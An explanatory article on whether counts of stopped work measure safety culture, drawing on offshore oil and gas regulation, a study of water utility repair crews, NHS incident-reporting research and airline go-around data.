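# Counts of stopped work as indicators of safety culture, and how they can be gamed

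## What is a stop-work count, and why is it taken as a sign of safety culture?

Stop-work authority is a rule that any worker may stop a job they think is unsafe, without punishment. Many firms in offshore oil and gas, construction and other dangerous industries have adopted it, and some of them keep a stop-work count, which is the number of halts or interventions recorded over a period, given as a total or a rate. A halt is any decision to stop, pause or refuse an activity for safety reasons, whoever makes it. An intervention is a worker stepping in to correct unsafe work, whether or not the work stops. Firms and industry bodies read the count as evidence of safety culture, the shared values and habits that decide how an organisation treats risk when safety conflicts with other goals.

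### From a refused lift to a monthly total

*Stop work authority enforced* (2021), a short notice from the International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), describes a fairly ordinary halt. A supply vessel was told to pick up an aviation fuel tank from an auxiliary platform. The master tried to tie up but could not, because the landing suited only a small crew boat. He also saw that his vessel had no suitable lifting gear for such a heavy load. He judged the operation unsafe, called it off and told everyone concerned. IMCA remarked that masters often have to juggle clients' expectations, and that his refusal showed the crew they could also refuse unsafe work.

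A refusal is counted only if somebody records it. In the British part of the North Sea, many companies do this through e-obs, a web application from the industry body Step Change in Safety. Workers enter a safety observation on a computer, tablet or phone and get feedback on it, as Step Change in Safety's *E-OBS Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Operators and contractors then share the data and look for trends, according to Step Change in Safety's *e-obs An Introduction*. Had the master worked under this scheme, his card would have added one to a running total of jobs stopped, but a reader would have needed the card itself to learn about the small landing and the missing gear.

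Step Change in Safety's *Monthly e-Obs Report* for May 2023 gives that total as 4,751 jobs stopped since January 2021, from 20 organisations and 3,654 users. (The dashboard in the same report appears to show 4,715, probably because someone swapped two digits.) The report gives no hours worked beside the figure. Without a denominator, the number of occasions to compare the count against, a reader can't tell whether 4,751 is a lot. The total is also cumulative, so it can only rise, and the scheme was still growing, with 95 new users in May alone.

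The obvious way to turn a stop-work count into a rate is to divide it by hours worked, as injury statistics do. In principle, it would be better to divide by the number of times work should have stopped, whether or not it did, but nobody has a list of those cases.

### Why firms looked beyond injury rates

Firms have long judged safety by lagging indicators, which measure harm that has already happened. The standard one in the United States is the recordable injury rate, which is the number of work injuries that employers must log by law, per 200,000 hours worked (about what 100 full-time employees work in a year).

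Recordable injuries are rare at well-run sites. The International Association of Drilling Contractors (IADC, 2025) counted 956 recordable incidents, including eight deaths, in 418 million hours of work that drilling companies around the world voluntarily reported for 2024. That is about 0.46 per 200,000 hours. The rate is similar in US waters, where the regulator was until recently the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement. Its *2020–2025 Performance Measures Data Table* (2026) lists 162 recordable injuries and illnesses in 69.5 million hours during 2025, a rate of 0.47. At that rate, a platform with 100 workers would record one about every two years. Fluor, a large engineering contractor, reported 0.36 for 2025, against an average of 0.90 for big American construction companies. After a quiet year at such a site, a manager can hardly tell whether the crew was careful or lucky. *Systematic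 Literature Review on Indicators Use in Safety Management Practices* describes injuries as "low-base-rate" variables, the academic term for this problem.

Injury rates are also a poor measure of the risk of a major accident, because most of the injuries they count are minor. Recent IMCA notices concern a finger caught in a door, a hand trapped against a handrail, and fingers hurt by a belt that was still turning. A well blowout has different causes, involving pressures, valves and the decisions people make about them, so a crew could eliminate hand injuries while the well became more dangerous. Even for the accidents that are counted, as *Impact of Safety Culture on Safety Performance; Mediating Role of Psychosocial Hazard* notes, lagging indicators do not give satisfactory information about the causes.

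So firms added leading indicators, which measure safety activity or conditions before harm occurs, such as late inspections and reports of near misses. *Corporate Responsibility*, a text covering 2020 from the oilfield services company Baker Hughes, names "observations, near misses, and stop work events" as leading indicators of the "health and maturity" of the company's systems. A later Baker Hughes page, *We are taking energy forward responsibly, with integrity and transparency*, presents 1.67 million safety observations and a recordable rate of 0.25 together as evidence of the company's focus on safety.

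Whether any of these measures predicts safety performance has to be tested. Lamar University's *Offshore Safety Culture Toolkit*, written with the American Bureau of Shipping and the University of Houston, calls its leading indicators "potential". It tells a company to correlate its own metrics with its safety performance, after adjusting the performance data so that different installations are comparable, and to have at least five years of metrics before trying this for the whole organisation. The toolkit includes stop-work authority in its assessment of safety culture. Under leadership, it looks for managers who promote the authority and have a track record of supporting workers who use it, and under personal accountability, for crew members who understand their part in it. An assessor would have to talk to the crew to learn this, because a count of stops does not show how people behave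 around them. *A rapid review of leading indicators to measure Australian farm safety culture* describes such indicators as "signs and signals" of a safe workplace and reports that few safety culture researchers have arrived at a final metric.

### What a policy and the US offshore rule require

What counts as a stop depends on who wrote the policy. Lavoie (2017), in *Stop Work Policy & Program*, set the bar low for the American observatory at Kitt Peak. Employees, contractors and even visitors must stop a task when they notice an unsafe condition, an error, an omission or just a "lack of understanding" that could lead to something undesirable. The procedure then runs as follows:

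1. The person says "I am using my stop work authority because" and gives the reason. All work on the task stops at once.
2. Those present tell everyone affected, move people away and make the area as safe as they can.
3. They discuss the problem. If they agree that the job was safe all along, they thank the person and carry on. If the concern is valid, they fix it before work restarts.
4. The person who called the stop and the responsible supervisor sign a form. Restarting takes one signature, from the supervisor, the safety manager or the project manager.

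Managers later review the forms to judge the quality of each intervention and to "monitor participation", and this second purpose starts to turn the forms into a count. Two details of the policy would affect that count. First, a stop goes on file even when everyone agrees that the job was safe. Second, the main text calls for documenting every stop, while the appendix calls for the form after an "imminent risk" stop, so two supervisors could follow the same policy and report different totals.

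Ken Hurwitz, an energy lawyer, traced stop-work authority to the general workplace safety laws that many countries passed in the mid-twentieth century. Norway and the United Kingdom now require offshore companies to have a stop-work scheme but leave most of the details to them, whereas the United States spells out the details for oil and gas operators in its federal waters. The American rule dates from April 2013, when BSEE added stop-work authority and five other requirements to the safety management systems that operators must run. The relevant section, 30 CFR 250.1930, was unchanged as of August 2026 in eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, part of the government's continuously updated edition of its regulations.

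Under that section, an operator must give all personnel, including contractors, the authority and responsibility to stop work or decline a task in the face of "imminent risk or danger", meaning anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. Anyone who receives notice to stop must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure the work stops in an orderly way. Only the person with "ultimate work authority", who has the final say over activities on the facility, can decide that the danger has passed. Operators must explain these rules to new arrivals and review them at safety meetings. Because the rule makes stopping a duty as well as a right, Hurwitz thought it an open question whether a worker could be legally liable for failing to stop.

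The federal rule's trigger is much narrower than Kitt Peak's. A telescope technician who halts a job because he does not understand the procedure has clearly made a stop under his employer's policy. The federal rule might not cover a drill-floor worker who does the same, though his company may set a lower threshold.

The rule does not require anyone to count stopped jobs. Operators must put the decision to resume work in writing and keep records of training and reviews for two years. They also file performance data every year, but the table that BSEE compiles from those filings covers hours, injuries and small oil spills, not stopped jobs. Any company that counts stopped jobs in US waters therefore uses its own definition. In July 2026 the Interior Department merged BSEE, which had enforced the rule, and the bureau that handles leasing into a new Marine Minerals Administration. According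 to *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026), critics objected that the merger reverses reforms made after the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, but they quoted no figures about stop-work authority.

### Five kinds of halt in one total

The simplest kind of stop is one made by a worker, which is what stop-work authority exists for. One example, from a list that Northwestern University gives its staff, is a welder who stops because nobody is on fire watch. The welder may be delaying people with more power than he has.

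A supervisor's intervention can look the same on a card as a worker's, but correcting someone junior takes much less nerve. It may not stop any work, either. The e-obs report for May 2023 mentions interventions over people who were not holding the handrail on the stairs or were on the phone. Presumably someone spoke to them and work continued.

An automatic shutdown involves no human decision. A sensor reads a pressure outside its limits and the system closes a valve. The number of these shutdowns depends on the state of the plant and on where engineers set the limits, so it doesn't show whether the crew feels free to speak up.

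Managers can also order a stand-down, which halts a whole site or every job of one type, perhaps after an accident elsewhere or when a storm is approaching. A stand-down may idle several hundred people. It could be counted as one halt, or as dozens if each crew files its own card.

Finally, a regulator can issue a stop order. In the United States, eCFR's *When may the Regional Supervisor direct an SOO or SOP?* lets an official suspend offshore operations or production when a company has broken a law, a regulation, an order or the terms of its lease or permit. For exploratory drilling in the Arctic, the regulator may also shut a company down if it is not fixing the problems its auditors found.

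A firm that adds all of these together counts a deckhand speaking up the same as an inspector halting work. The categories also overlap somewhat. The master who refused the fuel tank was both the most senior person on his vessel and a contractor turning down a client, and what he did was closer to declining a job than stopping one. IMCA still filed the case under stop-work authority.

### The case for counting

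Supporters of counting argue mainly that a firm gives something up when it stops a job. When a master turns down a lift, the client still wants its fuel tank and somebody pays for the wasted trip. A firm can produce safety posters, speeches and policies at little expense, but it loses hours, and sometimes goodwill, when a job stops. If its people stop jobs and suffer nothing for it, the firm has shown that it puts safety first when safety and production conflict. That is very close to what safety culture means, so the count looks attractive as a measure of it. Eric Bertolet, a corporate safety manager, made the related point in an interview with the magazine Safety+Health that managers have to lead by example even when productivity suffers.

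A poll in the same article, Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority*, suggests why the written policy alone would be a poor measure. Of 2,600 workers in 14 countries polled by the RAD Group, a consulting firm, nearly all had a stop-work policy at their workplace, yet over 60 percent expected to keep quiet if they noticed a hazard. The RAD Group advises companies on this sort of problem, and the workers were predicting their behavior rather than reporting it. Still, if almost every firm has the policy, having it cannot separate the good firms from the bad, though workers' use of it might.

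The argument from cost applies only to stops in the count that the firm chose and that cost it money. An automatic shutdown or a regulator's order can cost far more than a refused lift, but it doesn't show the firm's priorities because the firm didn't choose it. A reminder to use the handrail is voluntary but costs nothing. The argument is probably strongest for contractors, who worked 84 percent of the hours in US waters in 2025, according to BSEE figures, and who may risk their next contract when they stop a client's job.

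The other attraction of stops is that they are visible before anyone gets hurt. The refused lift revealed that the landing was too small and the vessel lacked the right gear, and the only loss was a wasted trip. Stops are also far more common than injuries. The e-obs total is equivalent to about 160 stopped jobs a month from 20 organisations, while the whole US offshore industry recorded 162 injuries and illnesses in 2025. These figures cover different waters and different events, but a safety manager who wants data every month will have many more recorded stops than injuries to review. Eddie Greer of the Board of Certified Safety Professionals went further, telling Safety+Health that if people stopped work every time there was an issue, "a lot of the fatalities and injuries would go away", though he gave no data to support this.

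Industry bodies already read the numbers in this hopeful way. *32,000 workforce observations reveal what's really driving safety in the UKCS*, from AGCC, the chamber of commerce in Aberdeen, reports that in the e-obs results for 2025, jobs stopped on safety grounds rose by 31 percent on the year before and recorded observations by 16 percent. The chamber takes this to show that people "continue to speak up". That may well be true, but the number of stopped jobs would also rise if more people used the system or the work became more dangerous.

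## What happens when workers stop a job, and how much of it is recorded?

*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a water utility where repair crews stopped jobs all the time but rarely thought of this as a safety decision. If the utility had asked the crews to log their safety stops, they would probably have left most of these out.

### Three months with the repair crews

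Jop Havinga, the first author, spent three months at the utility to learn how its safety management system affected people's work. In *How are stop work decisions made?*, an episode of the podcast The Safety of Work, he recalled overhearing two fairly new employees discuss how often they should stop. They had concluded that it was better to leave noisy night jobs and very big jobs to someone else. Havinga realised that he had been watching crews do this all along. After the original project ended, he searched his notes for every job that a crew had not finished or had needed help with.

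The notes come mostly from six crews, ten operators in total, who fix burst mains, leaking pipes, broken valves and fire hydrants. Some crews are a single operator with a truck, and others are two people with a truck and an excavator. A scheduling and dispatch office sends them from job to job. The work is fairly dangerous because crews dig beside traffic, open pipes under pressure, and sometimes come across sewage or asbestos.

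Havinga and his co-authors defined a stop broadly, as any case in which a crew considered not finishing, or decided not to finish, a job at the assigned time with its usual members. By that definition, crews stopped at least one job on more than half of the days he observed. Single operators handed over at least part of almost half their jobs, in several cases after only looking at the site. Two-person crews stopped less often, though still more than once a week on average. The paper omits the number of jobs and days behind these proportions, so "almost half" may rest on a fairly small sample.

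The crews had many reasons for stopping, and most had at least something to do with safety.

| Reason for handing over a job | How Havinga learned of it | Bearing on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Another crew had better tools for it | Observation | Often safer with the right tools |
| It needed a bigger crew | Observation | Often safer with more people |
| It would outlast the shift | Observation | Avoids tired workers |
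| Many customers would lose water at a busy time, such as dinner | Observation | Mostly a matter of service |
| It was in a rail corridor and nobody had arranged a railway observer | Observation | Direct |
| The noise could wake people at night | Conversation | Mostly a matter of service |
| It was long, not urgent and impossible to interrupt | Conversation | Slight |
| The operator was tired | Conversation | Direct |
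| The operator couldn't diagnose or solve the problem | Conversation | Depends on the problem |

Havinga compared each reason the crews gave with the conditions on site and with what other crews did in similar situations, and checked whether the decision came soon after the crew learned the relevant fact. Tools held up least well as a reason. One crew with older equipment was looking for a blockage near a house and risked damaging the pipes. They discussed handing the job to a crew with newer equipment, but instead changed their plan to reduce the risk and carried on.

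Some of these handovers were close to certain before the crew arrived. Members of the public report leaks without knowing exactly what they are seeing, so dispatch often sends the first crew mainly to find out what the job needs. Calling such handovers "stopping work" stretches the term. They must account for some of the high rate, but Havinga and colleagues don't say how much.

### What the checklists did

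The utility's written instructions implied when to stop. Before a job that involved a common hazardous activity, the lead operator filled in a checklist on a tablet, marking each safety measure as present. If a crew couldn't meet a requirement, it was supposed to cancel the work unless it got special permission.

Havinga saw a crew stop over a checklist requirement only once. An operator suspected that a job might be on the train lines, and when he reached the site he confirmed that it was inside a rail corridor. He called dispatch and his supervisor to say that the job needed a rail observer. He didn't open the checklist before or after the calls. Havinga later confirmed that the checklist included the requirement, so the rule had probably shaped what the operator knew, but he was working from memory.

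All but one of the crews said that at least one checklist they had filled in that day contained an item they considered impossible. Some ticked these items anyway, some left them blank and some put a cross. Crews also disagreed about what counted as "machinery" or an "authorised person". None of this changed how they did the work. The daily vehicle inspections had similar problems. One operator estimated that a two-person crew would need two hours to do them all thoroughly, and the depots had nowhere to wash a dirty excavator.

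On most of the days when Havinga talked to crews about their checklists, an auditor who applied the policy literally would therefore find jobs that should have stopped but didn't. The crews reasonably answered that the next crew would arrive with the same tools and face the same impossible item, so cancelling the job would delay it without making it any safer. The rail corridor was different because dispatch could arrange an observer, and the next crew would then work under better conditions. The crews seem to have based the decision to stop on whether somebody could do the job better later.

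### Why a count would miss most of these stops

A stop enters a safety count only if the worker thinks of it as a stop, sees it as a safety matter, and reports it. The water crews mostly thought of a handover as one stage in getting the job done, not as a stop or a safety matter. They told dispatch what the next crew would need and spent little time on what had gone wrong, and nobody asked them to defend the decision to hand over the job.

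The formal process is very different. Eric Bertolet, the safety manager who spoke to Safety+Health, described it in an article from SHRM, an American association for human resources professionals. In his version, managers promptly review every stop-work report, decide whether to investigate further, and tell the workforce what happened and what they learned. A plumber who stops a job because another truck has a better camera seems unlikely to start that process.

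The utility presumably had some record of the handovers, since dispatch had to send somebody else. But a scheduling record would show only that a job was reassigned, and an analyst would have to work out which reassignments had made anyone safer. Havinga and colleagues don't report how many stops the utility logged as safety stops, so their study can't show how many weren't logged that way. It does support the narrower claim that workers can stop jobs very often in ways that an ordinary stop-work count would miss.

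A rough comparison with the North Sea shows how much the definition matters. The e-obs total of 4,751 stopped jobs, spread over 3,654 users, is about 1.3 per user in nearly two and a half years. A two-person crew at the water utility, stopping more than once a week, would pass 100 in the same time. Many e-obs users joined late, and offshore work is very different from mending water pipes, so the comparison can't show that offshore workers fail to report their stops. Most of the difference probably arises because the water utility figure counts every handover, while e-obs counts only reported safety stops.

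The gap also weakens the argument that stops reveal a firm's priorities because they cost it money. The utility paid for its handovers, since somebody had to make a second trip, but it expected to pay, and no single handover was expensive enough to stand out. *Paper Safety Is Not Real Safety*, a podcast page from Veriforce, which sells contractor safety services, proposes a test: a firm has only a slogan if nobody can name the last stop that "cost real money". The water utility might well fail this test, even though its crews could stop a job with a phone call.

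Havinga and colleagues are cautious about linking the stops to safety culture, because the crews' ability to stop seemed to come mostly from thinking about how best to do the work, and less directly from how highly they valued safety. They add that a worker who values safety more will probably have a different idea of the best way to do a job. So even a perfect record of the handovers would reflect safety culture along with the number of spare crews, the equipment on each truck and how vague the public's reports were.

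### What workers say when someone asks

For *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with workers in various roles in the liquefied petroleum gas industry and asked why they stopped work, how they did it, what made it hard and what helped. They mainly concluded that stopping depends on a worker's surroundings as well as willingness. A written authority to stop has to be part of a workplace that supports it.

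They also found that workers stop in several ways. One is "transferring", or passing the unsafe work to somebody else, and Havinga and his co-authors classed the water crews' handovers under it. Transferring is hard to count because the first crew has stopped but the job goes on. If the second crew has the same tools and faces the same hazard, the firm has only changed who is exposed to it.

According to the summary in Havinga and colleagues, workers in the focus groups found it harder to stop a job when they feared how others would react, disagreed about the risk or doubted that people would find them credible. Having to justify the decision could also discourage them, and their experience and job security mattered too. Support from managers and teammates made stopping easier, as did a written policy that workers could cite as their reason.

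Stopping was easier at the utility mainly because people listened. One operator dismissed "zero harm" as a motto but said that if you stop because something feels unsafe, "people take you seriously". Operators knew of colleagues who had stopped because they were tired and had not suffered for it. Handovers were also so common that one more didn't make anybody stand out.

The same crews had reasons to keep going. They disliked leaving an open hole, which is a danger to the public, or filling it in for the next crew to dig out. They felt more pressure when a customer had no water than when a leaking meter was wetting the grass. If a job was urgent and no other crew was free, they carried on. Workers at the most remote depot talked most about the burden that stopping a job put on colleagues, probably because they were more likely to hear what happened to the jobs they had handed over.

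The crews stopped easily partly because they didn't have to explain themselves. If the utility required a form for each handover, it would have a more complete record, but crews would again have to justify stopping, which the focus groups had named as an obstacle, and they could stop less often as a result.

### How far one utility generalises

The focus groups describe stopping as a challenge, while the water study describes it as routine. The difference is probably due partly to method. David Provan, who worked on the focus-group study and hosts The Safety of Work, said that he and his colleagues never watched a stop as it happened. People asked in a meeting about stopping for safety will tend to remember tense occasions and forget routine ones, such as leaving a job for a crew with a bigger digger. The two studies are not fully independent, since Andrew Rae was an author of both.

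A water crew can usually leave a small leak for tomorrow, and dispatch has other crews to send. Because the crews are scattered, they know more about each job than anyone in the office does, so the office has little reason to argue. Few of these conditions hold on a drilling rig or during a hospital operation, where nobody can hand the task to another team and leave. Provan raised the cases of a pilot who refuses to take off with 300 passengers aboard and an operator who shuts down a nuclear power station. Havinga agreed that there are probably many such hard decisions, but argued that there are also many easy ones that safety people hardly consider.

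The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, describes one such hard case in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016). In 2012, an explosion on a Gulf of Mexico platform owned by Black Elk Energy killed several workers. All 24 people on board worked for contractors, and the offshore regulator found that they had not stopped work because they feared losing their jobs. Workers at the Tosco refinery in California had also told the Board that they felt pressure to keep production going.

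Havinga and colleagues accept that it is difficult to know how far their findings apply elsewhere, and they noted in 2021 that few studies had looked at workers' experience of stopping a job. The rate of stopping they found shouldn't be applied to other industries. It is safer to conclude that some stops go unrecorded, because a single utility is enough to show that a firm can have a low count even when its workers stop readily. Black Elk shows that workers can also stay silent out of fear, and an outsider can't tell from a low count alone which is happening.

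### How a duty to stop can turn into blame

Fear of punishment is the usual explanation for workers' silence, and the American offshore rule forbids reprisals against those who stop a job. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board pointed to another danger in the rule, close to Hurwitz's question about liability. Because the rule makes stopping a duty as well as a right, an employer can say after an accident that a worker failed in that duty. The rule's protection against reprisals doesn't mention workers who arguably should have stopped but didn't.

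The worker may not have understood the danger. A crew member who doesn't know what a pressure reading means can't judge that the risk is imminent, yet after a blowout the reading will look like an obvious warning. The Board thought this left workers to choose between being criticized for stopping and being blamed for carrying on. Some might respond by trying not to notice certain activities, so nobody could later say they had known. The Board expected this to reduce safety reporting too, which would lower any stop-work count.

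The Board reasoned mainly from the wording of the rule and gave no example of a worker blamed in this way. James Junkin, a host of the Veriforce podcast, says that in nearly 30 years of investigating incidents he has consistently seen stop-work authority used afterwards to shift blame to a worker who didn't speak up. This is one man's account from a company with services to sell, but Havinga and colleagues also note that stop-work policies often create an obligation and a way to hold workers accountable.

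Many people in the industry want stopping unsafe work to be a duty. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Lessons from Offshore Operations in Other Regions* (2018), Chris Connor, who managed the drilling rig West Leo, said that stop-work authority should be called "stop-work obligation". He told his crew at every meeting to stop if they saw an unsafe condition. Connor credited training and following rules in general for the rig's rise from 17th to first among 19 in its division in about 14 months, so the rise is weak evidence for the duty. A better argument is that a duty gives a nervous worker an excuse. "I have to stop this" is easier to say to a supervisor than "I've decided to stop this", and the focus groups reported that workers found it useful to have a policy to cite.

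Others treat stopping only as a right. Sallman and Engler (2022), in *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives*, a guide for the United Steelworkers union, define it as workers' right to stop unsafe work until somebody has investigated and dealt with the hazard. Rick Engler is a former member of the Chemical Safety Board.

The British and Norwegian provisions that the Board cites concern only safety representatives, whom workers elect to speak for them. These provisions are narrower than the Board suggested when it held up both countries as having removed the duty from the workforce. Under the British regulations, a representative's powers don't impose duties. Under the Norwegian law, a representative isn't liable for the employer's losses when work halts, which protects only representatives who stop a job. Ordinary workers may still have duties under other laws,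 and Weber and colleagues start from the premise that workers are legally obliged not to perform unsafe work.

British and Norwegian law also make some stops visible outside the company. In American waters, management chooses the person who decides when work restarts. In Britain, if two or more safety representatives believe there is an imminent risk, they must tell the installation manager, who must then report it to a government inspector. If the inspector prohibits the activity, the regulator decides when it can resume. In Norway, a safety representative can halt work until the labour inspectorate rules on it. A regulator could count these cases without relying on the company's forms. There would be few, though, because the Board saw the regulator as a backstop and expected a well-run installation to settle most concerns itself.

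## Does a high count mean a good safety culture or a bad one?

A high count can mean either. One site may record many stops because its workers speak up, and another because so much of its work is dangerous that even a timid crew stops fairly often. The two are hard to tell apart because the count depends on several things besides people's willingness to stop.

### Five factors behind one number

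Leaving out needless stops for simplicity, the count is a product of five factors:

> recorded stops = jobs × share that warrant a halt × share of those noticed × share of those stopped × share of stops recorded

A job warrants a halt if somebody ought to stop it, whether or not anyone does. Each later share applies only to the jobs that remain after the previous step, since workers can't stop a job over a danger they haven't noticed. The calculation below covers two invented sites over a year.

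| | Site A | Site B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Warrant a halt | 1%, or 100 | 4%, or 400 |
| Noticed | 80%, or 80 | 50%, or 200 |
| Stopped | 75%, or 60 | 30%, or 60 |
| Recorded | 50%, or 30 | 50%, or 30 |
| Dangerous jobs that go ahead | 40 | 340 |

Both sites record 30 stops. At site A, 40 dangerous jobs go ahead, 20 because nobody noticed the danger and 20 because somebody noticed and carried on. At site B, 340 go ahead, and in 140 of those somebody had noticed the danger. A head office that received only the stop counts would have no reason to worry more about site B.

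Both sites did the same number of jobs, so dividing by that number doesn't help. Comparing them requires *f*, the share of dangerous jobs that workers stop, which is the share they notice times the share of those noticed that they stop. It is 60 percent at site A and 15 percent at site B. For every job that workers stop, (1 − *f*)/*f* dangerous jobs go ahead, or about 0.7 at site A and 5.7 at site B. Stop-work forms can't supply *f*, because workers fill them in only for the jobs they stopped.

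Safety culture affects most of these factors, but not all in the same direction. A firm that takes safety seriously will usually maintain its equipment and plan its jobs better, which lowers the count because fewer jobs warrant a halt. It will also train people to spot danger and back them when they stop, which raises the count. If site B became like site A over five years, its count would be 30 at both the start and the end, so the improvement would not show.

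### When the count falls or rises

Suppose that site A's count drops from 30 to 15 the following year. At least four different changes could have caused this.

| Change at site A | Recorded stops | Dangerous jobs that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 40 |
| Half as many jobs | 15 | 20 |
| Half as many of the jobs warrant a halt | 15 | 20 |
| Workers stop half as many of the dangers they notice | 15 | 70 |
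| Workers record half as many of their stops | 15 | 40 |

A rate per job or per hour worked would reveal the first change, because the rate would stay the same while the count fell. In the other three cases, the rate would also fall by half. So the same drop could mean that the site has become twice as safe, that workers are less willing to stop work and nearly twice as many dangerous jobs go ahead, or that people are tired of filling in forms. In practice several factors will change at once, and with a count this small, some of the drop could be chance.

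A rising count is also hard to interpret. In the North Sea e-obs figures for 2025, stopped jobs rose by 31 percent but recorded observations of all kinds rose by only 16 percent. As a rough check, if people had simply become keener to fill in cards, both numbers should have risen by about the same proportion, but stopped jobs per observation rose by about 13 percent. This could be because people were more willing to stop work or because the work was more dangerous.

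### More incident reports in English hospitals

Many safety professionals would reply that reporting habits vary far more between workplaces than hazards do, so a high number is usually a good sign. English hospitals provide a large test of this view. Their staff report patient safety incidents, events during care that harmed a patient or could have. Because an incident report isn't a halt, the formula no longer needs the share of dangers stopped. The other factors have close equivalents: the number of admissions, how often something goes wrong, how often staff notice, and how often they report it.

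The National Patient Safety Agency began collecting these reports from acute hospitals in November 2003. Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009), in *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, analysed reporting from all acute hospitals in England over 18 months, starting when each hospital joined the system. They then compared the reporting rates with other data on the same hospitals.

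Hospitals with higher reporting rates scored better on safety culture and incident reporting in the NHS Staff Survey, and had better risk management ratings from the NHS Litigation Authority, which handled negligence claims. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which Hutchinson and colleagues took as a sign that these hospitals were reporting more incidents of other types. That seems plausible, because a fall is harder to overlook than a wrong dose. But the smaller share could also mean that these hospitals gave more wrong doses.

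In this study, hospitals that reported more had a better safety culture by two independent measures, which supports reading a high count as a sign of good culture. But reporting rates had no apparent link to standardised mortality ratios, which compare a hospital's deaths with the number expected for its patients.

Hutchinson and his co-authors attributed the lack of a link to low reporting. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety*, looked again for a link when the system was receiving over a million reports a year. They had 5.9 million reports from 2003 to 2013, covering 148 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. To compare the trusts, they used the 399,751 reports from 2011. The median trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions. Howell and Burns's team expected trusts that reported more to have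 lower mortality, more satisfied patients and fewer legal claims.

None of this held for the overall reporting rate. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none, its correlation with mortality was −0.01. With patients' ratings of their care it was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance. The paper's results also don't support the statement in its abstract that trusts with more reports faced fewer claims. The correlation with claims per bed was −0.15, which could easily be chance, and a regression that accounted for staffing and other factors showed no significant link either. Howell and colleagues advised against using reporting rates to assess hospital safety.

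They also compared each trust's reporting rate with what its staff had said in the survey.

| Staff survey question, in short | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| The trust encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| It tells staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
| I reported an incident in the last month | 0.18 |
| The trust keeps reports confidential | 0.17 |
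| It acts to prevent further incidents | 0.13 (may be chance) |
| I saw an incident in the last month | 0.09 (may be chance) |
| It treats staff involved in incidents fairly | 0.07 (may be chance) |
| It punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

The pattern is roughly what we would expect if reporting reflects culture. Trusts get more reports where staff feel encouraged to report and fewer where they expect punishment. How often staff saw incidents seems to matter less than how the trust treats reports, although the differences between such small correlations could be due to chance. The strongest correlation, 0.26, accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in trusts' rankings. Several of the questions are about reporting itself, so some correlation with the number of reports is almost inevitable. The broader question of whether a trust treats people fairly is closer to what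 most people mean by culture, and the answers to it showed no clear link with the number of reports.

### Why the reports didn't track safety

One possible reason is that the mortality index is a poor measure of safety. Howell and colleagues acknowledge a study that found it only weakly related to the proportion of avoidable deaths. If so, reporting might accompany safer care even though the mortality figures don't show it.

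The formula suggests another explanation. A careful hospital has fewer incidents to report but reports a larger share of them. If these two effects are about equally strong, the correlation between reports and safety will be close to zero even though culture matters a great deal. The hospital data can't distinguish this from reporting rates being unrelated to safety.

Staff also report only a small share of incidents, so a small change in reporting habits can affect the count more than a real change in harm does. Sari and colleagues reviewed patients' case notes at an NHS hospital in 2007 and found, according to Howell and colleagues, that the reporting system had picked up only 5 percent of the errors that caused harm. US government inspectors put the figure at 14 percent for Medicare patients in 2012. A hospital that raised its share from 5 to 10 percent would double its reports with no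 increase in harm.

Something like this happened across England. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, as they were joining the system, and about 1.09 million in one year by 2013. Hospitals can't have become 16 times as dangerous in that time, but they don't seem to have become much safer either. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations*, a 2018 commentary, notes that the system had received over 4 million reports by then, while long-term studies of care offered little evidence of improvement.

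Breaking the counts down by department still doesn't settle whether a high count is a good sign or a bad one. The odds that a reported incident had done no harm were about three times as high for pharmacies as for other places in the hospital. Howell and colleagues suggest that pharmacists catch errors early because they check prescriptions so closely, but accept that pharmacies may just have more near misses. Trusts with more doctors per bed reported less harm, which they tentatively attribute to safer care. But doctors file fewer reports than other staff, so a hospital with more doctors could have the same amount of harm and report less of it.

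Reports of deaths might be more informative, because a death is harder to overlook or leave unreported. Trusts with higher mortality did report slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.16), but this is weak evidence, because only 688 deaths were reported nationwide in 2011, fewer than five per trust. Still, if staff report nearly every case of some event, a higher count mostly means that the event happened more often, which is a bad sign.

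Together, the two studies offer modest evidence that more reports are a sign of a workplace where people feel able to report, but no evidence that they are a sign of safer care. Another way to learn about culture is to ask staff directly. Nuffield Trust's *Safety culture in the NHS*, an indicator last updated in December 2025, uses answers from the staff survey.

### Aborted landings and the share that should have happened

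Airlines can find out how often somebody should have stopped, which hospitals and building sites mostly can't. When a landing isn't going well, pilots can go around, meaning they abandon it, climb away and usually try again. Most airlines require this if the approach is "unstable" below a set height. An approach may be unstable because the aircraft is too fast, too slow, off its path or descending too quickly, or because the crew hasn't finished its checklists. Aircraft record much of this automatically, so an airline can find the unstable approaches in the data afterwards without relying on pilots to report them.

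*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, compares go-arounds with the number of unstable approaches. Drawing on earlier analyses, it reports that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable, and that crews continued to land in 95 to 97 percent of those. Organisations that had tracked their own figures said off the record that crews went around in about 3 to 5 percent of unstable approaches, and that this had hardly changed for a long time. A couple of airlines said their crews went around nearly every time.

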